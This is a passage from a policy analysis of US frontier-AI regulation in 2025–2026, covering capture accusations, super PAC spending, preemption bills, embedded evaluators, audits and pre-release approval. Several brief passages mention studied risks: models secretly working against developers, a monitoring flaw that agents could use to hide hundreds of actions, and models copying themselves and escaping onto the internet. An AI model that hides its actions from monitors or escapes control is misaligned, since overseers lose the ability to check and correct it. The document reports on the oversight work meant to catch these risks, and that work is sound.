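The best-known charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic came eleven months before Amodei's call for pacing. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September.

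Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and said that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. He also argued that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because it sold to tens of thousands of them.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 burdens start-ups. The remark about customers is weaker. Most start-ups that buy Claude are not the ones that might one day compete with Anthropic, so a rule could hold back potential rivals without harming Anthropic's customers.

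Sacks's claim about the state frenzy was exaggerated. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few dealt with frontier models, and no single laboratory could plausibly have caused most of the rest. Anthropic did influence the laws that concerned it, however. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. She therefore expects less industry resistance to a federal law modelled on them.

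Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than influence, and the evidence on its other requirements is mixed. New York cut its penalties by 90% and expanded its exemption for challengers, while Illinois added an audit requirement that applies to Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Nobody has shown that either company asked for the lower penalties.

OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In August 2025 it asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By 2026 it was taking part in negotiations over the Illinois law, and in July its policy chief, Chris Lehane, praised "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. Much of this support was easy to give,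 because a company that already has to follow California's rules loses little if New York copies them. The Illinois audits were a new requirement, so OpenAI's cooperation there is stronger evidence that its position changed.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Each side funded its own political groups. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story from just after the November elections.

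| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the primary of Alex Bores, author of RAISE | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI, while Public First backed fewer candidates in harder races. Bores lost his primary in June even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did. But Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

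Leading the Future also lost support because of the fight over Bores. Brockman, who had already given it $25 million, dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. By late October the AI groups were changing tactics in response to hostility from voters of both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One was Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, after Leading the Future and its allies had spent more than $4 million on her.

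Personal donations were even larger. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). These donors care about much besides AI, so the totals don't measure spending on AI policy.

Public First's spending is the better evidence for the European complaint, because Anthropic, a leading laboratory, is paying to elect people who want stricter rules. But the group's candidates favour laws that would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as anyone else. Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for start-ups in these disputes, wanted fewer rules, and so did the president of OpenAI, the start-ups' largest potential competitor.

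The election may not decide much by itself. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

### The federal bills

Congress has argued more about preemption, meaning federal law that displaces state law, than about whether to regulate frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a milder law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

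On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would impose federal transparency and audit duties on frontier developers and, for three years, ban state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO criticised the ban on state laws, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it.

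Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but opposed it as written. He would have accepted replacing the three state frontier laws with an equivalent federal one, but he expected courts to read "specifically regulating" as covering more than those three. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office confirmed the ban would also apply to California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

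Obernolte and Trahan then split the package and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a frontier developer is "large" if over the past three years it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must also hire a licensed outside body to assess their precautions continuously.

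This changes who counts as small. The three firms below are invented, and each has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Invented firm | Under the state laws | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $30 million revenue last year, $60 million over three years, $2 billion spent on AI | Lighter duties only | Large |
| Software company: $700 million revenue last year, $1.8 billion over three years, $600 million spent on AI | Large | Lighter duties only |
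| Leading laboratory: $20 billion revenue last year, $30 billion over three years, $50 billion spent on AI | Large | Very large |

The FRONTIER Act is therefore harder on the start-ups most likely to reach the frontier. If the full duties cost $10 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, they would equal a third of the start-up's latest revenue. But they would add only 1.5% to its average AI spending of $667 million a year, so investors who can pay for its computing can also cover the duties.

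The bill also addresses the worry that officials might later lower the thresholds. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets a Commerce Department official raise them by regulation but gives no power to lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of cheaper hardware and better software. The bill is less reassuring for open-weight developers. It lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, and it sets no minimum amount of computation for people who modify someone else's model.

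### Which preemption would favour large firms

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Large companies now bear nearly all of those duties, so they would get most of the relief. The bill leaves alone state laws on chatbots, children and hiring, so small firms' complaints about those rules would remain. The one benefit for small developers would be that no state could later extend its frontier rules to them.

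The June draft's broader ban would have done more for small developers, because California's training-data law has no $500 million exemption. For three years, which Fiefia calls "a lifetime in AI", it would also have stopped states from trying out new rules on how companies build models.

On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the ban with "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would remain in force. This option suits large companies least, because they would have to meet the federal standard and any state's stricter one. But it could also lead to expensive disputes over which state laws count as stricter, and large companies can afford those better than start-ups can. If a state lowered the revenue threshold, the argument that these laws burden small firms would regain much of its strength there.

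The largest firms would benefit most from a weak federal law that has a low threshold and overrides stricter state laws. Such a law would impose paperwork on challengers while shielding the leaders from tougher duties. Anthropic's draft bill from October came close to this, though Amodei has since asked for a federal floor.

None of these bills has become law. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will need at least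 four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump could still veto a bill that passes.

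## Audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationwide. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's practices against a standard and reports the result. Critics worry that audits would cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. They also worry that auditors will come to depend on the few firms that pay them, or that those firms will write the standards. Reducing the cost of audits can make it harder to keep them independent, and vice versa, because rigorous audits cost more than lenient ones.

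### What the auditor examines

The Illinois auditor must check whether a developer has obeyed the act and assess its internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch its own mistakes, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer hires the auditor but must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs. This includes unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

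The audit is only as demanding as the developer's own promises. Much of the act requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so a company with a vague framework has few specific commitments to break. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate safety policy. A bad finding in Illinois would give the state evidence for a fine but wouldn't by itself take a model off the market.

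Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. In its original form, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that chose to be certified would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certifiers that depended on developers' fees would have had a reason to compete by being lenient. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have kept a public register and taken complaints about misconduct. The bill would not have required developers to commission audits.

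| Arrangement | What the outsider examines | Who chooses the outsider | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | The developer, within conflict-of-interest rules | Publication and a possible fine |
| California, SB 813 as introduced | Whether a model meets the certifier's standard | The developer, from state-approved bodies | No certificate and no extra legal protection |
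| California, AB 1405 as introduced | Left to other laws and contracts | The developer, from enrolled auditors | Left to other laws and contracts |
| White House accord | Whether safety controls and monitoring work | The company | A board committee oversees repairs |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed questions about alignment and monitoring | OpenAI | Varies; some publish reports that OpenAI can redact |

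### How much access evaluators have received

Embedded evaluators with employee-like access were the first step of Amodei's September plan. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

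Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms are a concession, because Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. So far only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

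METR previously worked from much less material. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Six people inside the company can follow up on such answers, but they can't read everything. Anthropic compares the six to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and have processes that have been examined for decades. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

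OpenAI has delivered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
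- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

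Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

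Even limited access can reveal serious faults. METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. The researchers found several weaknesses in its monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

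### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

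Critics see the accord as rules that its signatories wrote for themselves ahead of legislation. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The blog AI Central argues that a law based on the accord would suit the signatories because they already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. Open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to build these from scratch.

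However, the accord requires very little and binds nobody. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, and Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal effect. AI Central itself complains that the signatories promised less than they had publicly demanded that month. Mark Zuckerberg, who had rejected Amodei's plan, praised the accord, which is unsurprising because it leaves so much to the companies.

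The reply is convincing about the present, since a challenger that never signed has no new costs. The critics have a stronger case about the accord's plan for the companies to meet regularly and set standards. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, so the signatories can fill in the details. Smaller firms could face a real barrier if Congress later adopted standards built around the leading laboratories' computing systems and staff. Adopting only the four layers, with the revenue threshold that states already use, would have little effect on most small firms.

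### What an audit might cost a challenger

Nobody has published a reliable price for a full audit of a frontier developer, but staffing costs allow a rough estimate. The Future Society's 2023 memo implies a cost of about €24,000 per evaluator per month. At that rate, a team like Apollo's would cost about €580,000 for four months. A team of six, the number METR has at Anthropic, would cost about €1.7 million for a year. That is about 0.4% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and about 0.003% at Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

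Relative to revenue, the smaller firm's burden is therefore more than a hundred times heavier, but it is still small. These figures leave out computing and the developer's own time, and salaries have probably risen since 2023. If the true cost were ten times higher, the smaller firm would pay about 4% of its revenue. That would hurt, but it would be much less than the cost of frontier training.

The shortage of evaluators could matter more than their fees. Anthropic and OpenAI both use METR, and the alternatives are hard to count because there is no official register of qualified frontier evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but experienced staff take longer to find than money. Evaluators who want to study the most capable models also have reason to favour the largest laboratories. A smaller developer could wait months for a qualified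 team. That delay would be an inconvenience under Illinois's yearly audit, but it would hold up sales if a law required an audit before each release.

### What happened when companies had to audit their controls

American accounting law offers a precedent whose effects have been measured. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also send it. The outside auditor must then test those controls and give an opinion on them. The White House accord has the same basic structure, but for safety controls instead of financial ones.

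Companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million had to comply with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) from late 2004, while smaller ones got more time. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), the economist Peter Iliev compared similar small companies on either side of this threshold. Compliance nearly doubled their audit fees. It also led them to report earnings more conservatively, which suggests that the audits did some good. On balance, though, it reduced small companies' market value.

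Iliev's design is stronger than a simple comparison of large and small companies because the firms near the threshold were otherwise similar. But he measured the first years, when auditors were still learning the work, and regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies lost their exemption. It also found that large companies paid more in total, while small ones paid more relative to their size.

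Congress responded to the burden in 2010 by permanently exempting companies below $75 million from the auditor's part of section 404. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission extended the exemption to many companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue.

The exemption gave companies a reason to stay small. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies below the threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable firms. They also disclosed more bad news, which helps keep a share price down. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, 2024) found companies clustering just below several regulatory thresholds, and estimated from this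 that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. But these costs explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed American companies.

Exempting small companies from audits can also cost them money. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because they failed to find and fix weak controls. An exempt AI developer might likewise save an audit fee but miss a security flaw. But outsiders could bear much of the loss, which is a reason to consider a small developer's models as well as its revenue before exempting it.

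Frontier developers probably have less reason than those listed companies to stay below a threshold. A company with $500 million in sales that hopes to catch Anthropic would lose far more by refusing to grow than it would save on an audit. The accounting evidence applies better to smaller firms that a low threshold might cover, such as specialist developers who adapt open-weight models.

### Auditors who depend on the audited

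Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small AI assessors are exposed to similar conflicts of interest. An assessor may rely on one laboratory for most of its income, employ former laboratory staff who still hold shares there, or hope for a job at the company it is assessing. Research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour even without fraud.

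The arrangement with Accenture resembles Andersen's position. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The fee may be smaller than The American Conservative's account suggests, because Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, not that Anthropic will pay Accenture that amount.

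The non-profits are more financially independent of AI companies. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) audited Google DeepMind without payment. It refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts credits for using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

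An evaluator that refuses cash still depends on the company for access, without which it can't evaluate anything. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which evaluators to let in, which is the problem Kristian Kersting identified, and either can decline to renew an arrangement. But the fear of losing access hasn't stopped METR from publishing findings that embarrassed both companies.

This dependence could affect competition as well as safety. A lenient auditor saves a leading laboratory money and trouble, while a challenger without a long relationship with an auditor might face a stricter one. Customers and regulators may also trust an established evaluator's report on Anthropic more than an unknown firm's report on a newcomer. No one has yet measured these effects in AI, since the first compulsory American audits are more than a year away.

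### Ways to make auditors more independent

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

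An AI regulator could assign auditors to companies, as in Gujarat, but Gujarat had many auditors doing a standard measurement. There are few frontier AI evaluators, and they disagree about what to measure. The regulator would also need enough expertise to match evaluators with companies, and the industry could try to capture the regulator. A small developer might fear that an evaluator it hadn't chosen would take the developer's methods to a larger rival.

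With public funding, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly. The money could still come from the industry, as it does for the board that oversees American auditors, which charges listed companies according to their market value. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled industry funding for AI audits. As a hypothetical example, if developers paid 0.1% of their yearly revenue above $500 million, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay $100,000, and one with $50 billion would pay $49.5 million. This would also ease the burden on small firms. But a few companies would supply most of the money, and they could press legislators to cut the levy after an unwelcome report.

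Rotation limits how comfortable an auditor and a client can become with each other. Sarbanes-Oxley requires an accounting firm to change the lead partner on a company's audit every five years. Changing the whole firm would be harder in AI, where an evaluator may need months to learn a laboratory's systems and there may be no suitable replacement. Each change also gives more people access to secrets. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

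Published standards would make it harder for a laboratory to seek out a lenient auditor, and a challenger would know what to prepare. But the science of evaluation isn't ready to support a detailed standard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said of tests involving several interacting agents, "It's a mess." A detailed standard adopted now could make every developer pay for tests of doubtful value, while a vague one would leave decisions to the auditor's judgement.

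Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's treatment of independent assessment a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from a rule that reserved the work for accredited auditors. Such a rule could keep out incompetent auditors, but if accreditation were expensive, it might also exclude small non-profits and leave challengers with fewer auditors to choose from.

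## Licences and approval before release

Under a licence or an approval procedure, a developer can't release a model until an official agrees, whereas an auditor usually reports on models the developer is already selling. Of all the safety rules proposed for AI, this comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. Sam Altman asked Congress to require licences in 2023 but later turned against them, and in June 2026 Dario Amodei said the government should have the power to block unsafe models. Nobody can yet measure how such a rule would affect AI companies, but economists have studied how similar rules affected drug makers and cement makers.

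### Altman's proposal of 2023

In May 2023 a senator asked Altman what rules he would make if it were up to him. Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). Models would have to pass set tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results. He wanted to require licences only for the far more powerful systems he expected later.

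Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman why he was so willing to be regulated, and Altman replied that the technology had serious downsides as well as benefits. He had also told the senators that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A law requiring every developer to do the same would have delayed his company little. But the witnesses didn't split according to commercial interest. IBM, a much larger company than OpenAI, opposed a new agency, while the scientist Gary Marcus, who didn't run a frontier laboratory, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs.

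GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman thought oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Two days after the hearing, he wrote on Twitter that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone, and that start-ups and open-source models were important. A start-up would therefore have been exempt only until its model was capable enough to reach the threshold, when it would have needed the same licence as OpenAI, whatever its revenue.

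Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in October 2023 of attempting regulatory capture that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source developers. Both men and developers of open models signed a Mozilla statement warning that the wrong regulation could concentrate power. Open-source developers had a particular reason to worry about licences, which might require them to control who uses a model. They give up that control when they publish the weights. Meta shared their interest because it published the weights of its Llama models.

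Congress never passed a licensing law, so the critics could point to a possible motive but not to a policy shaped to serve the firms. Two of the senators at the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing body that September. President Biden instead issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

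Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). He also said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. If he had wanted licences mainly as a defence against rivals, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when cheap Chinese open-weight models were competing with OpenAI's. But the new administration disliked regulation, so he could equally have changed his mind for political reasons.

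### The White House and the drug comparison

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, revived Washington's interest in pre-release approval. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

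Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), made the process voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered" frontier models. The order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentator at Just Security who favoured compulsory review pointed out that the order still builds much of what a compulsory system would need, above all a government test for dangerous models.

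Ten days later the administration cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, and then asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), he argues it may be worse than formal licensing, which he also opposes. A licensing law would make officials publish their reasons and let companies appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back on sale.

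The June episode hurt one of the largest American laboratories, so official discretion doesn't always favour incumbents. But Anthropic could afford to keep its models off the market for weeks while its executives talked to the White House. Londoño notes that the claims about Fable's weakness came from another private organisation. Nobody has shown that it wanted to harm a competitor, but if officials act on such reports without publishing the evidence, any company could try to use one against a rival.

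### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's bill

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* the same month. He had supported disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and legislators who guessed wrong would have imposed pointless work. He had learned from Anthropic's safety policy that minor requirements can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model because it tests aircraft and can ground unsafe ones.

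Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic itself would probably have escaped them in 2023. A covered developer would have to test its models for four risks:

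- help with biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control over an AI system
- automated research that could make the other three worse

An outside evaluator would review the results. Anthropic suggests that an agency could act against a developer if required reports or evaluations are missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. This differs from a licence because a developer that has met the requirements can release its model without waiting for permission.

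To prevent favouritism, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court, might be forbidden to act on its own opinion of the risk, and should hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard. A single standard would stop officials from demanding more of a newcomer's model than of an equally capable one already on sale. A shortage of evaluators could still hurt challengers. If a smaller developer can find only a team with too little time for a proper review, the agency could block its next model for that reason alone.

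Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn is open to a different criticism, because it gave the government only one of the weakest versions of the blocking power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill required proof of an imminent disaster and a court's agreement, left automated research out of the grounds for blocking a model, and barred other federal agencies from suspending one. Anthropic had just had trouble with arbitrary officials, and these limits would protect any developer from such officials.

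Other proposals differ in what happens if the government objects or does nothing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state laws. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the government access but wouldn't let it stop a release, according to King & Spalding. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would let the NSA set conditions, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would also require developers of other advanced models to get permission both to build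 and to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

| Proposal | Check before release | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Compulsory access for testing | No, it can only give guidance |
| Anthropic's autumn draft | Testing, with regular reviews by registered evaluators | Only through a judge, to prevent an imminent disaster |
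| Anthropic's June framework | Testing, with regular reviews by an outside evaluator | Yes, after one of four listed failures |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | NSA review for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Yes, unless it misses the deadline |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Approval by a new federal department | Yes, every covered model needs permission |

None of these bills has passed either, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

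### What approval adds to disclosure

Under California's disclosure law, a developer can release its model the same day it publishes the required reports. If it needed approval before release, it would also have to wait, without knowing for certain how long or what officials would decide.

A firm deadline for the review matters more to a small developer than the cost of the tests. Suppose the start-up in the earlier example has one model, nothing on the market and $100 million in cash, and spends $20 million a month. A 60-day review, the longest the American AI Security Act allows, would cost it about $40 million, which is painful but something investors can plan for. If officials could extend the review indefinitely, it could last longer than the start-up's cash, which would run out after five months.

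A company with several models can also survive a refusal more easily. If officials reject one application in five, a start-up with one model has a 20% chance of having nothing to sell. A company that submits five models has about one chance in 3,000 of losing them all, if the decisions are independent. They may not be, because one company's models often share the same flaws. Even if all five were rejected, though, the company would usually have older models to sell in the meantime.

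Regulators' discretion also gives familiar companies an advantage. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, even an agency that nobody has captured approves them faster. A regulator that has already examined five Claude models will probably need less time for the sixth than for the first model from a new company. Written standards and deadlines reduce this advantage but can't remove it.

### Drug approval after 1962

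From 1938 an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the review. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA to approve it. The American AI Security Act is closer to the 1938 system than to the 1962 one, because it lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

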